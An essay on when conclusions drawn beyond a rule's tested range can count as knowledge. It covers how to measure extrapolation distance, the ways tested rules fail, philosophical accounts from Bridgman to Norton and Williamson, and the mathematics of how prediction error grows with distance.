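# Long Extrapolations: When Conclusions Beyond the Tested Range Count as Knowledge

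## What an extrapolation is and how its length is measured

Extrapolation means applying a rule beyond the conditions in which people have tested it. A population forecast for 2080 is an extrapolation, and so is the claim that a drug tested in adults will work at half the dose in children. Interpolation, which is usually safer, means estimating a case that lies between observed ones, such as the temperature at 2:30 when someone has read the thermometer at 2:00 and 3:00.

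People have to extrapolate because tests are finite and many of the cases they care about lie outside them. Extrapolation has a bad name because it easily goes wrong. SAS (2019), a maker of statistical software, describes a common classroom exercise in which students fit a model to population growth, run it far into the future and get trillions of people or a negative number. *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (King and Zeng, 2006) gives a simpler example. If a straight line predicts that one more year of schooling adds $1,000 to annual income, it also predicts that 10 more years add $10,000 and 50 more years add $50,000. The last figure is silly, but all three come from the same calculation, which doesn't show where the results stop being sensible.

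The *tested range* of a rule is the set of conditions under which people have checked it against observation. The length of an extrapolation is the size of its *gap*, the distance from the edge of that range to the case the conclusion is about. A *regime* is a range of conditions in which the same causes dominate and the same rule holds approximately. A regime can extend far beyond the tested range, so a very long extrapolation can still be correct if it stays inside one regime.

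### Choosing a scale

The length of a gap depends on the scale used to measure it. The gap from 10 to 1,000 is 990 units by subtraction and two powers of ten by division. Subtraction suits a quantity whose effects add up, such as distance driven, where each further kilometre adds to the fuel used. Division suits a quantity that grows by multiplying, such as the number of bacteria in a colony.

Even on a fixed scale, rules differ greatly in how far they can be extrapolated. In *Following an idea to its logical conclusion*, the mathematician Cook imagines a dose-response curve that is straight between 10 and 100 milligrams. He thinks nobody in his right mind would extend the line to a kilogram, four powers of ten above the top of that range. But he would not be surprised if it failed before 200 milligrams, a single doubling. Newton's mechanics, by contrast, is usually adequate for everything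 between the subatomic and cosmic scales.

The length of a forecast is often best measured against the length of the record it is based on. Twenty years ahead is four times the length of a 5-year record but a tenth of a 200-year one. The University of Texas at Austin's *Extrapolation Beyond the Range of the Data* illustrates the problem with short records using men's best times in the 100 metres between 2001 and 2009. Extending the trend up to 2006 gives times for 2008 and 2009 that are noticeably too slow. Extending the change between 2008 and 2009 to 2013 gives implausibly fast times, because it repeats one year's improvement in each of the next four years.

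The length of an extrapolation can be measured in rarity rather than time. *Arguments Whose Strength Depends on Continuous Variation* (Franklin, 2013) gives the example of an engineer who has fifty years of river levels and wants to estimate the height of a rare flood. An estimate of the once-in-a-hundred-years flood is much more secure than one of the once-in-a-thousand-years flood, although either could happen next spring. The first flood is twice as rare as anything the record can be expected to contain, and the second is twenty times as rare. Franklin advises asking of all arguments of this kind, "In what space, exactly, is this variation?"

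### Several variables at once

With one variable, it is easy to see where the data stop, but with two or more, a case can lie within the range of each variable and still be far from every observation. Course notes from Dalhousie University call this "hidden extrapolation". The University of Texas page illustrates it with a roughly elliptical cloud of points and one point noticeably outside it.

In an example from SAS, fourteen observations run from 10 to 30 on one variable and from 62 to 95 on the other. A new case at 12 and 65 is within both ranges. But only one observation has a first value below 22, and its second value is 90, so the model has no data near the new case.

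The textbook remedy is to replace the ranges with the *convex hull*, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the observations. In two dimensions, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around a set of pins. Estimates inside the hull count as interpolation and those outside it as extrapolation. King and Zeng applied this test to a common question in political science, what difference democracy makes. They took 5,814 country-years (one country in one year), hypothetically changed each autocracy into a full democracy and each full democracy into an autocracy, and left the other variables alone. Only 28.4 per cent of the resulting cases fell inside the hull of the real data. Poland as an autocracy in 1990 was inside, since there have been autocracies otherwise like Poland, but Canada as an autocracy in 1996 was outside.

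A yes-or-no test doesn't measure the size of the gap, so King and Zeng also calculate a distance. For each variable they take the difference between the two cases, divide it by that variable's range, and average the results. A value of 0.3 means that the cases differ, on average, by 30 per cent of each variable's range. By this measure the SAS case at 12 and 65 is 0.36 from its nearest observation. King and Zeng found essentially no real country-years within 0.1 of a democratic Saudi Arabia in 1996, but about a quarter of the data lay that close to a fully democratic Hungary in 1989.

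Unlike that average, the *Mahalanobis distance* accounts for how variables vary together. Its square is (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m), where x is the new case, m is the mean of the data and S is the covariance matrix, which records how much each variable varies and how much each pair varies jointly. Suppose height and arm span correlate at 0.9. Someone two standard deviations above average on both is about 2 units from the centre. Someone equally tall whose arm span is two standard deviations below average is nearly 9 units away, although neither measurement is remarkable by itself. *Modeling Shipping Emissions* (2026) uses this distance to show how far the ships in a test lie from those used to train a model, and notes that a step counts for more in a direction where the training data vary little.

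Any such scale still needs a point where extrapolation begins, and the choice of that point is partly a matter of convention. *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials* (2026), which concerns computer models of the forces between atoms, divides the Mahalanobis distance by a threshold so that 1 marks the boundary of the training data, although between 2 and 5 per cent of the training atoms lie beyond it.

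Holes in the data are another difficulty, because a case can lie in the middle of the hull with no data near it. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) argues that large gaps of this kind should be treated like new territory, and proposes measuring them by the distance to the nearest training point. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) likewise associates interpolation with regions where the data are dense enough.

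With very many variables, checking whether a case falls inside the hull stops being useful. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that above about 100 dimensions a new case almost never falls inside the hull of the old ones. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that every test image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, lies outside the hull of the training images, though not very far outside. If every new case is an extrapolation, calling it one is no warning, and cases can be distinguished only by how far outside the hull they lie.

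### Two ways a tested rule fails

A rule can fail because of an *unrecognised term*, an influence too small to notice in the tested range that grows large outside it. Cook's example is a football field. Doubling the length of two parallel sides doubles the area, and doubling it again makes the area four times the original. By the fifteenth doubling, the sides are thousands of kilometres long, and the area no longer doubles at each step because the Earth is curved.

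On a globe, two straight lines that leave a short side at right angles slowly converge, as meridians do between the equator and the pole, so the strip between them covers less ground than length times width. For a field that starts 110 metres long, the shortfall after one doubling is about two parts in ten billion. After ten doublings the strip is 113 kilometres long and the shortfall is still only 0.005 per cent. After fifteen the strip is 3,600 kilometres long and the shortfall is 5 per cent, and a sixteenth doubling raises it to 20 per cent. A seventeenth is impossible because the two sides meet after 10,000 kilometres. The curvature reduced the area from the start, but the shortfall roughly quadrupled with each doubling until near the end, so for most of the sequence it was too small for a surveyor to notice.

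The other way to fail is to cross a *critical point*, in the broad sense of a value at which behaviour changes abruptly in kind. Suppose someone measures the density of water only between 20 and 90 °C. Within that range, cooler water is always denser. University of Calgary's *Water Properties* lists 971.8 kilograms per cubic metre at 80 °C, 983.2 at 60 and 998.2 at 20. A straight line through the readings gives about 1,010 at 0 °C, and a parabola, which fits them better, gives about 1,002. The true figure is lower, at 999.8, because water is densest near 4 °C and expands when it cools further.

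The maximum was easier to foresee than the freezing, however. It is a bend in a smooth curve, and it leaves a trace in the densities at higher temperatures. A cubic fitted to the same readings has a maximum near −2 °C, so an experimenter with precise data and some reason to try a cubic might have suspected one. Jones and Harris (1992), in *ITS-90 Density of Water Formulation for Volumetric Standards Calibration*, fitted an equation to densities between 5 and 40 °C and found that they could drop a term included in an older formula, valid from 0 to 150 °C. They attributed this at least partly to leaving out the region from 0 to 4 °C. Freezing leaves no such trace. At 0 °C, under ordinary pressure, water turns to ice with a density of about 917 kilograms per cubic metre, a drop of 8 per cent, and a curve fitted to the warm readings cannot show the temperature at which this happens.

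Better instruments thus partly protect against an unrecognised term, since they can reveal it earlier. They help much less with a critical point, where we need either an observation from beyond it or a theory of why the change happens.

### Knowing, expecting and acting

A conclusion beyond the tested range can be true without anyone knowing it. Philosophers generally hold that to know something, a person must believe it truly, have good grounds, and not be right merely by luck, though their theories differ on what counts as luck. The water example shows why the condition about luck matters. Someone who has measured only from 20 to 90 °C, and has concluded that cooler water is always denser, will correctly infer that water is denser at 0 °C than at 20 °C. But the rule is false below 4 °C, and the answer is right only because the expansion between 4 and 0 °C is too small to undo the contraction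 between 20 and 4 °C.

A conclusion is probable, rather than known, when the evidence favours it, perhaps heavily, but leaves a real possibility that it is false. Whether a conclusion is worth acting on also depends on the stakes and the consequences of waiting. The engineer with fifty years of river levels does not know how high the thousand-year flood will be, and may doubt that any single figure is even probable. But the dam still needs a height, and a best estimate with a generous margin is a better basis for choosing one than no estimate. King and Zeng similarly say that a researcher who finds that a question requires extrapolation may still wish to proceed if the question is important enough. A conclusion is *provisional* if people use it for planning but hold it open to revision until someone has tested the gap.

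It is unclear how a long gap affects a conclusion. Franklin observes that greater closeness by and large makes for a stronger argument, but adds that "it remains unclear how much, or why". King and Zeng prove that two rules which fit the data equally well can disagree more the farther one goes from the data, but their proof excludes rules that jump, and freezing is a jump. The examples also don't sort by length, since the rule for the field stays nearly accurate when extended a thousandfold, while the rule for water fails within 20 degrees of a tested range 70 degrees wide. In *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, a reply to critics, King and Zeng recommend their distance tests for the usual situation, in which the researcher is unsure of the true rule's form. This suggests that distance may matter chiefly as a measure of ignorance. Evidence is needed to settle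 whether length itself weakens a conclusion or only indicates something else that does, such as a greater chance that different causes have taken over along the way.

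## Philosophical accounts of knowledge beyond the tested range

If the length of an extrapolation only indicates something else that weakens its conclusion, we need to know what else is weakening it. Philosophers have given several answers, which are easiest to compare by applying each to the same case.

An experimenter hangs loads of 10 to 500 g from a light steel spring with 25 coils, each 2 cm across, of wire 1 mm thick. Every extra 100 g stretches the spring another 2 cm, a proportionality known as Hooke's law. Extending the rule gives a stretch of 12 cm at 600 g, 1 metre at 5 kg and 100 metres at 500 kg, which are 1.2, 10 and 1,000 times the heaviest load tested.

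According to standard engineering formulas, the prediction for 600 g is right. From about 2 kg, the steel no longer springs back fully, so 5 kg permanently deforms the coils and the rule fails. At 500 kg the wire snaps, and the spring contains only about 1.6 metres of wire, far too little to reach the predicted 100 metres. The experimenter starts with only the readings and knows none of this.

### Bridgman: concepts and measuring operations

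Percy Bridgman, a physicist at Harvard, had a practical reason to worry about untested ranges. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him. Every existing gauge broke down at those pressures, so he had to devise new ones to measure them.

Bridgman (1927), in *The Logic of Modern Physics*, argued that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations", meaning the steps used to measure it. On his view, someone who can find the length of any object knows all there is to know about what length is. He concluded that concepts have no meaning in regions that experiment has not reached. He called the statements people still make about those regions "conventionalized extrapolation", which only future experiments can justify.

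His main example is length. To measure a house, we lay a rod along it repeatedly. To measure a large piece of land, surveyors sight along beams of light and assume that the beams are straight. For the most distant stars, astronomers must also assume that a connection between brightness and spectral type, found among nearer stars, continues to hold. Physicists calculated the diameter of the electron from equations that nobody had verified at that scale, and verifying them would require measuring lengths that small. Bridgman thought that "length" named several concepts, which share the name because their measurements agree wherever two methods overlap. He accepted the shared name as a convenience, provided that physicists remembered where one method replaced another. The mathematics does not show where this happens, since the same equations of motion cover a star and an electron, even though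 the fundamental concepts, in his words, "become hazy" as the range increases.

The experimenter can check the predictions for 600 g and 5 kg with the same weights and a longer ruler. At 500 kg the procedure fails, because a snapped spring has no stretch to measure. On this reading, the length of an extrapolation matters only if it reaches a point where the measuring procedure no longer works. Bridgman's strict wording would make the 600 g prediction, one-fifth beyond the data, as meaningless as the 500 kg prediction, a thousand times beyond, because experiment has reached neither. That is hard to accept when the experimenter knows exactly how to test the 600 g prediction.

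The 5 kg load is a worse problem for him. The prediction is false, but its meaning is clear and anyone can check it with a ruler, so a test of meaning cannot detect this kind of error.

In 1949 Bridgman accused Einstein of abandoning, in general relativity, the attention to operations that had made special relativity a success. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Einstein replied that a physical theory does not need an independent operational test for each of its assertions. If he is right, a statement about an untested region can get its meaning, and perhaps some support, from a theory that experiments support elsewhere.

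One of Bridgman's own examples seems to favour Einstein. Physicists could not directly measure the distance between planes of atoms in a certain crystal, so they used X-ray readings and the wave theory of light to calculate it as 3 × 10⁻⁸ cm. The spacing and the crystal's density together give the weight of its atoms, and from that weight physicists could predict the densities of other crystals. Those predictions succeeded. Such checks extend knowledge to lengths too small to measure with a rod, and Bridgman agreed that they greatly restore our confidence.

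### Cartwright and Hoefer: how far a law reaches

In *Fundamentalism vs the Patchwork of Laws*, Cartwright (1994) is concerned with the truth of the laws of physics rather than their meaning. She grants that they are literally true where physicists have shown that they work, but argues against the further belief that they hold everywhere, which she calls fundamentalism.

Cartwright borrows an example from the philosopher Otto Neurath, in which the wind sweeps a thousand-dollar bill across St Stephen's Square. Newton's second law, F = ma, gives the bill's acceleration if we know the total force on it. Mechanics has a model for gravity but none for the wind's action on this piece of paper. Most people would assume that the wind still exerts a force, though one too complicated to calculate. She thinks this assumption is faith, because the successes of mechanics show "that the theory is true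 in its domain, not that its domain is universal". She doesn't count aeroplanes as a counterexample, because engineers build them to fit the models that work, whereas the bill "comes as it comes".

Optical fibres show how a narrow success can look like a general one. In some glass fibres, pulses of light keep their shape over vast distances because one process widens them while another narrows them. The two processes cancel only if the fibre suits the power and frequency of the laser. Low losses alone are not enough, though it would be natural to assume they are. When researchers first tried the idea in 1980, the available fibres and lasers happened to match. Extending the result to other lasers would have been a mistake, but the successful trials gave no sign of this. Cartwright concedes, however, that a more general theory of light and matter explains the whole episode, as a fundamentalist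 would expect.

Hoefer, in *For Fundamentalism*, defends universal laws with the example of hydrogen. Physicists can solve the Schrödinger equation, the central equation of quantum mechanics, exactly for the hydrogen atom. The differences between the resulting energy levels match the light that hydrogen emits, without anyone having to adjust a model. A hydrogen atom in a laboratory instrument is much the same as one in a living room, so the simplest hypothesis is that the same law governs both. Hoefer complains that Cartwright's limit comes "dangerously close" to allowing no induction at all. To satisfy her, someone would have to derive what happens in the cylinder of a car engine from quantum mechanics. Nobody can, but he thinks this failure shows the limits of our calculations rather than of the law.

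In making this defence, he concedes that present theories are not finally true, and that the laws he believes in are their ideal replacements, which nobody has yet written down.

In a reply printed with Hoefer's chapter, Cartwright says that hydrogen atoms do not behave the same everywhere, because different influences act on them in different places. In her view, a theory holds, roughly, as long as its concepts can correctly describe all the influences that matter. She also offers a rule of thumb, that "smaller inductions are better warranted than larger". She comes closer than the other philosophers discussed here to treating the length of an extrapolation as a reason for doubt in itself, but the limit she sets on a theory depends on what it can describe, not on distance from the tested range.

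On her view, the experimenter's model of an elastic spring fits at 600 g, as far as anyone can tell. At 5 kg the spring deforms permanently, which the model leaves out, so engineers use other models. A patchwork is a fair description of their practice. Hoefer could answer that the same forces between iron atoms hold the spring together at 10 g but not at 500 kg, and he would probably be right. But the experimenter is extending Hooke's law, which nobody considers fundamental, and it fails at 5 kg whether or not some deeper law is universal. Both philosophers could accept what physicists call effective theories, which come with a stated scale beyond which they may fail.

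The main weakness of Cartwright's account is that it gives little help in predicting where a model will stop fitting. Nothing in the readings up to 500 g shows that deformation will matter at heavier loads. The experimenter could hang 5 kg on the spring and find out, but would then have no need to extrapolate to that load.

### Norton: the facts behind an inference

In *A Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher of science John Norton (2003) judges an inference by what is known about the material. He compares inferring that all samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C because some do with inferring that all samples of wax melt at 91 °C because some do. The two inferences have the same form, but the one about bismuth is secure and the one about wax is poor. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally share their physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for many different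 mixtures. Even the rule about elements has exceptions, since sulphur and some others have more than one form, with different melting points.

Norton concludes that particular facts about the subject, rather than any universal rule, make an induction good. He says that these facts *license* the inference, and he summarizes the view with the slogan "All induction is local".

Norton treats curve fitting in the same way. He argues that simplicity, a common reason given for choosing a straight line, depends on which variables and which family of curves we choose, and that good choices reflect what we believe about the system. We try exponentials for growth, and sines and cosines for anything that repeats, such as the tides. *Applications of small-e empiricism* (Norton 2026) adds the example of a gas, whose pressure we expect to be roughly proportional to its density "over a small range" of values.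 This fact supports fitting a straight line but also limits how far we can extend it.

The experimenter, then, needs facts about steel more than extra readings below 500 g. Metals stretch in proportion to the load up to an elastic limit, and engineers have measured that limit for spring wire. These facts support the prediction for 600 g and count against the one for 5 kg. They can also make a conclusion a thousand times beyond the tested range more secure than one ten times beyond it. The experimenter can be almost certain that the spring will break at 500 kg, because ordinary spring wire of this thickness breaks under less than 200 kg even when it hangs straight. It is much harder to say exactly how far the spring will stretch at 5 kg.

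On this account, an extrapolation's length matters only when it takes us past the facts that justify the inference. How far we extrapolate also depends on the scale we choose. Nobody has hung more than 500 g on this spring, but laboratories have pulled similar wire until it broke. If we measure the stress in the steel instead of the load on the spring, 5 kg falls within the tested range.

But the licensing facts are generalisations too. The experimenter must have a reason to think that this wire resembles the laboratory's samples, and that reason will rest on other facts. Norton accepts that this chain of reasons continues and leaves open how it ends, though he sees no sign that it must go on for ever. Skeels's *A Tale of Two Nortons* describes him as ending it with facts, which, unlike beliefs, do not require justification. That may explain what makes an inference good, but it is little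 help to the experimenter, who has to rely on beliefs about the wire and may be mistaken. In his later work, Norton holds that the facts of a mature science support one another in many directions, and that the resulting circles are harmless.

This is plausible for steel, which metallurgists and engineers know a great deal about. It is less reassuring at the frontier of a science, where facts are scarce and people most want to extrapolate. Daniel Steel, another philosopher of science, calls a related problem the extrapolator's circle. To show that an untested case is similar enough, we may already need the knowledge that the extrapolation was supposed to provide.

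### Goodman and Stanford: rival rules that fit the same data

A further worry is that the readings always fit more than one rule. Nelson Goodman illustrated this with an invented word, "grue". As Norton states it, a thing is grue if it is green and examined before some future time T, or if it is blue and not examined before T. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits both the claim that all emeralds are green and the claim that all are grue, but the claims imply different colors for emeralds first examined after T.

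It is easy to build a rival of this sort for the spring. Suppose the experimenter used only three loads: 10, 250 and 500 g. If m is the load in grams and s the stretch in centimetres, the straight line is s = 0.02m. A rival is

s = 0.02m + c(m − 10)(m − 250)(m − 500).

The added term is zero at all three tested loads, so the rival fits the readings perfectly whatever the value of c. If c makes the term add 0.1 mm at 600 g, the two rules never differ by more than 0.03 mm between the tested loads, which is too little to see on an ordinary ruler. At 5 kg they differ by 52 cm, and at 500 kg by about 600 km. More readings require more brackets in the term, but the same method always produces a rival that fits.

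Such a term can go undetected within what Bridgman called the "penumbra of uncertainty" around every measurement. He considered this penumbra as much an unexplored region as high velocities were. A tested range is therefore limited in precision as well as in extent.

The length of an extrapolation matters a great deal when the rivals are smooth like this one, as it did with the Earth's curvature and the football field. Other rivals depart from the straight line just beyond the tested range. For example, a rule on which the spring stops stretching at 501 g also fits every reading, and it makes the prediction for 600 g as doubtful as any longer extrapolation. How much length matters depends on which rivals deserve to be taken seriously, and we cannot determine that from the readings.

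The philosopher W. V. O. Quine proposed excluding "grue" because, unlike "green", it does not pick out a natural kind. Norton objects that nobody has a general account of natural kinds, and that scientists identify them from the central terms of their theories. His reply means that we again rely on background facts when we ignore the rule that breaks at 501 g, because we know of nothing in steel that could depend on where an experimenter stopped testing.

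Kyle Stanford raised a more realistic form of the problem in a 2006 book. He was worried about "ordinary theoretical alternatives of the garden variety scientific sort", as Norton quotes him, that scientists have "simply not yet managed to conceive of", rather than rivals that philosophers invent. Past scientists often failed to think of such alternatives, so present scientists are probably missing some too. Someone who had only ever handled lightly loaded springs might never think of permanent deformation. Stanford's argument is related to the *pessimistic induction*, which takes the failure of past theories as a reason to expect present ones to fail. Larry Laudan's well-known 1981 list of failed theories includes those of phlogiston, caloric (a supposed fluid of heat) and the ether.

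Those who think that present science is often true have several replies, most of which Norton collects. Moti Mizrahi objected that lists like Laudan's include only failures, so he drew random samples. Scientists had abandoned 15 per cent of the 40 past theories he sampled and 12.5 per cent of the 40 laws. The samples are small (six abandoned theories out of 40 is compatible with a true share of about 7 to 29 per cent), but they suggest that Laudan's list is unrepresentative. Elay Shech argued that the sciences have differed so much across fields and centuries that no common fact justifies inferring present failures from past ones. Stathis Psillos pointed out that the pessimistic argument ignores the direct evidence for present theories. As Norton says, it would be odd to ask an astronomer to doubt that the planets circle the sun because Ptolemy thought otherwise. Norton himself replies that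 Stanford shows only that scientists might be mistaken, not that they are.

I find Psillos's reply the most convincing of these for well-tested claims.

It has less force far from the tests, where there is little direct evidence to ignore. However, neither side has sorted its cases by distance from the tests. Laudan chose theories whose central terms turned out to refer to nothing, and Mizrahi counted theories that scientists had given up. A theory can fail in both ways and still predict well within its tested range, so neither count shows whether predictions fail more often farther from the tests. Stanford's argument has the same limitation. In the spring example, it gives a reason to be cautious about both 600 g and 5 kg, but no reason to trust one more than the other.

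### Safety and normality: being right without luck

So far the question has been what supports a prediction. A different group of philosophers asks whether someone who makes a true prediction could easily have been wrong.

Ernest Sosa, in *How to Defeat Opposition to Moore* (1999), calls a belief *safe* if the person could not easily have held it while it was false. He contrasts this with Robert Nozick's older condition that a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. In Sosa's example, he drops a bag of rubbish down the chute of a tall building and knows that it will soon be in the basement. If it had somehow snagged on the way, he would still have believed it would arrive, so he fails Nozick's condition. The experimenter fails it too, since a spring that was going to give way at 600 g could have produced the same readings up to 500 g. Nozick's condition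 would rule out most knowledge by extrapolation, but an extrapolated belief can still be safe if such a failure could not easily have happened.

Timothy Williamson, in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), adds that knowledge needs a margin for error, so a person who knows something must also avoid error in sufficiently similar cases. The steel in our spring begins to deform near 2 kg. At 600 g, a slightly weaker wire would still have stretched by 12 cm, so the experimenter can know that prediction. At 1.95 kg the rule still works roughly, but it would have failed with a slightly weaker wire, so the experimenter's prediction is correct but isn't knowledge. On this account, whether a prediction can be knowledge depends on its distance from the nearest case in which the rule fails. Distance from the tested range matters only because a longer extrapolation is more likely to come close to such a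 case.

Awkwardly, this means that two experimenters can have identical evidence when only one of them has knowledge. Suppose a second spring gives the same readings up to 500 g but begins to deform at 605 g. An experimenter who predicts its stretch at 600 g is right, but only just, and so does not know. Neither experimenter can tell from the evidence which of them has knowledge. Safety therefore offers little help to someone deciding whether to trust a prediction, though it may be a good account of what knowledge is.

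Laws also pose a problem for safety. If a spring of this kind could not easily have behaved differently, then even a lucky guess at the right rule could not easily have been false. Defenders of safety usually respond by looking at the method that produced the belief, but it is unclear how broadly to describe that method. The experimenter's prediction of the stretch at 600 g can be described as extending a straight line by a fifth, which usually works, or as extending it by any amount one likes, which often fails.

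Jeremy Goodman and Bernhard Salow, in *Epistemology Normalized* (2023), explain knowledge in terms of normality. If a possibility is sufficiently less normal than the actual situation, a person can know that it does not obtain, even though the evidence doesn't rule it out. It would be very abnormal for a sound spring to behave perfectly at 500 g and collapse at 600 g, but not at all abnormal for a light spring to lose its shape at ten times the tested load. The account fits this example well, but our sense of what is normal comes from long experience with springs. For a material that nobody has put under load, we might have no idea what would be normal at 5 kg.

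Andrew Bacon's *Inductive Knowledge* (2020) examines a puzzle about when such knowledge begins. Suppose an experimenter knows, after fifty readings, that a spring obeys a law. The experimenter may have known before hanging any weights that the readings would fall on a line only if there was a law, but that would be a surprising thing to know in advance. If the experimenter instead learned this from the readings, it is hard to explain how they supplied that knowledge. Taking more readings within the tested range does not remove the puzzle.

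Norton would avoid these questions by dropping truth from the definition of knowledge. He argues that we can confirm a claim about the world only by finding strong support for it, so we should ask only how strong that support is. If a well-supported claim turns out to be true by some unexpected route, he counts that as a success, and he thinks the history of science is full of such successes. The strength of the support may be all that matters to someone deciding whether to hang 600 g on the spring. But Norton's approach gives up the distinction between knowing something and having good evidence for it while being right only by luck.

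### Where the accounts agree, and what evidence could settle

Most of these philosophers would trust the prediction for 600 g, and none of them has to accept the ones for 5 kg and 500 kg. On their accounts, a long extrapolation fails when the measuring operations change, the model leaves out something important, the known facts no longer apply, or a rival rule takes over, and not because of distance alone. For the spring, most of these problems begin at about the same load, where the steel starts to deform.

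Even so, distance can matter because small risks add up. Norton notes that a 20-year-old man in the United States will live another 20,319 days on average. If he infers each day that it will not be his last, he will be right 20,318 times and wrong once. But he would be very unwise to infer that he will be alive in 80 years, even if no single day before then looks dangerous. This is probably the best argument for Cartwright's rule of thumb, although it doesn't show how quickly the risk grows in any other field.

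Records of past extrapolations could show whether failures become more common as predictions move further from the tested range, provided researchers collected the predictions without first knowing how they turned out. Researchers could test Norton's view by comparing predictions that rested on known mechanisms with predictions that only extended a curve equally far. They could also check whether anyone had thought of the causes of the failures beforehand, which would bear on Stanford's argument.

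Other disagreements would remain however much of such evidence we collected. Bridgman and Einstein could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a statement without its own operation means anything. Norton and Williamson might disagree about whether to call a method's results knowledge, even if they agreed on how often it succeeds. And we can make a rule like Goodman's fit any evidence we collect by placing its break just beyond the last observation.

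## What mathematics shows about error and distance

Mathematics can show how quickly error grows with distance, but only given an assumption about how the rule behaves beyond the tested range. Different assumptions give very different rates.

### Noisy readings and the right formula

Suppose the rule really is a straight line everywhere, and the only difficulty is that each reading is slightly off. Someone takes n readings, each with an independent random error of standard deviation σ, and fits a line by least squares. The error in predicting a new reading at x₀ then has variance

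σ²(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx),

where x̄ is the average position of the readings and Sxx is the sum of their squared distances from that average. The 1 is for the random error in the new reading itself, and 1/n is for uncertainty about the height of the line in the middle of the data. The last term is for uncertainty about the slope, which matters more the farther we extend the line.

With one reading at each whole number from 1 to 10, x̄ is 5.5 and Sxx is 82.5. The typical error, which is the square root of the variance, is 1.05σ at the centre, 1.16σ at x = 10, 1.9σ at x = 20 and 10.5σ at x = 100. This is a mild increase for such a long extrapolation. If the line is y = x, the predicted value grows tenfold between x = 10 and x = 100, so the error is about the same percentage of the prediction at both points.

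Spreading the readings out takes less effort than adding more of them to reduce the error. Spreading the original ten over twice the range would halve the uncertainty in the slope, while it would take forty readings at the original positions to do the same.

These figures depend heavily on fitting a straight line. Fitting a parabola to the same ten readings, in case the rule bends slightly, raises the typical error from 1.9σ to 9σ at x = 20, and from 10.5σ to 388σ at x = 100. The readings barely constrain how much the rule bends, so most of the apparent precision at x = 100 comes from assuming that it doesn't bend.

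### The wrong formula

Suppose the true rule is y = x + 0.01x², but someone uses y = x. The omitted term is 1 per cent of the fitted value at x = 1, 10 per cent at x = 10 and 100 per cent at x = 100. The term is unrecognised, like the Earth's curvature in the football field example.

An error of 10 per cent at the edge of the data can be hard to notice, because an experimenter who fits a line to readings from the true curve will not get y = x. The slope changes to account for most of the missing term. Apart from noise, the fitted line is y = 1.11x − 0.22, which is within 0.12 of the true curve at all ten positions. The table compares the line's actual error with the typical error given by the variance formula when σ is 0.5.

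| x | True value | Fitted line | Actual error | Computed typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.25 | 5.33 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 11.00 | 10.88 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 24.00 | 21.98 | 2.02 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 200.00 | 110.78 | 89.22 | 5.23 |

At x = 100, the usual 95 per cent interval runs from about 99 to 123, but the true value is 200. The interval does not reflect this error because it is calculated on the assumption that the relationship is linear. The experimenter has to estimate σ from the scatter of the readings around the line, and the missing term increases that scatter by only about 1 per cent, so the interval is almost exactly as narrow as it would be if the relationship were linear.

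More readings in the same range would further narrow the interval around the wrong value. The experimenter would need about 370 readings between 1 and 10 to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the bend. A single reading at x = 30 would very probably reveal it, since the line is off by 6 there and the computed error is only 1.4.

### Smooth functions and their singularities

The experimenter may know that the rule is smooth without knowing its formula. One strong kind of smoothness is called *analyticity*. A function is analytic if, around every point, it equals a power series, which is a sum of multiples of 1, x, x² and so on. Polynomials, exponentials and sines are all analytic. If we know such a function exactly on a short interval, we can in principle work out its value everywhere else, a process called *analytic continuation*.

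This result requires exact data. Trefethen (2019), in *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation*, proves that if we know the function only to within some error ε, however small, its value outside the data could be anything. For any target outside the data and any value we choose, there is a polynomial that stays within ε of zero on the data and takes that value at the target. Adding it to the true function gives a rival function that is also consistent with the readings. The rival rule for the spring, with its adjustable constant c, was a simple case.

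Trefethen also assumes that the function stays within known limits over some larger region, which restricts how much other functions that fit the data can differ from it. If we know the function to d digits on the data, we know it to αd digits elsewhere in the region, where α falls from 1 at the edge of the data to 0 at the edge of the region. The shape of the region determines how fast α falls.

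These regions lie in the complex plane, where each number has a real and an imaginary part. A function that is smooth at every real number can still have a *singularity* at a complex number, which is a point where the function becomes infinite or otherwise stops being analytic. For example, 1/(1 + x²) is smooth on the real line but infinite at x = i and x = −i, where i is the square root of −1.

If the region is a large disk around the data, accuracy falls slowly. Suppose we know a function to 12 digits within a distance of 1 from the origin, and know that it stays bounded out to a distance of 100. We then have 6 digits at a distance of 10, 3 digits at about 32 and none at 100. Accuracy falls much faster in a narrow strip, because singularities could lie just outside it anywhere along its length. In a strip that extends 1 unit to either side of the path, only about a quarter of the digits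 are left after 1 unit, and the number then falls tenfold every 1.47 units. After 6.28 units, the number of correct digits has fallen by a factor of 15,000, so getting 3 correct digits there would require starting with 45,000.

Covering the distance in small steps doesn't help, because the errors compound even when each step looks safe by itself. The classical method of analytic continuation, due to Karl Weierstrass, uses one power series to calculate another a little farther on, then repeats the process. Trefethen finds that, even with the best choice of steps, this method divides the number of correct digits by about 26 million over the same 6.28 units.

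Demanet and Townsend (2016), in *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions*, study a situation closer to the experimenter's. They take equally spaced readings between −1 and 1, each wrong by at most ε, and ask how well anyone can predict the function at a point x beyond 1. They assume that the function is analytic and stays within known limits inside an ellipse around the data. The size of the ellipse is given by a number ρ, the sum of its longest and shortest radii. Up to some slowly varying factors, the best achievable error is ε raised to the power

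α(x) = 1 − log(x + √(x² − 1))/log ρ.

For 1/(1 + x²), the largest ellipse that avoids the singularities has ρ = 1 + √2 and crosses the real line at √2, or about 1.41. By the formula, extrapolation keeps about half the correct digits at x = 1.1, 29 per cent at 1.2, 14 per cent at 1.3 and none at 1.41. Readings accurate to 16 digits would give about 8 correct digits at 1.1 and 2 at 1.3. Readings accurate to 3 digits, which are more typical outside a laboratory, would give less than one correct digit at 1.2.

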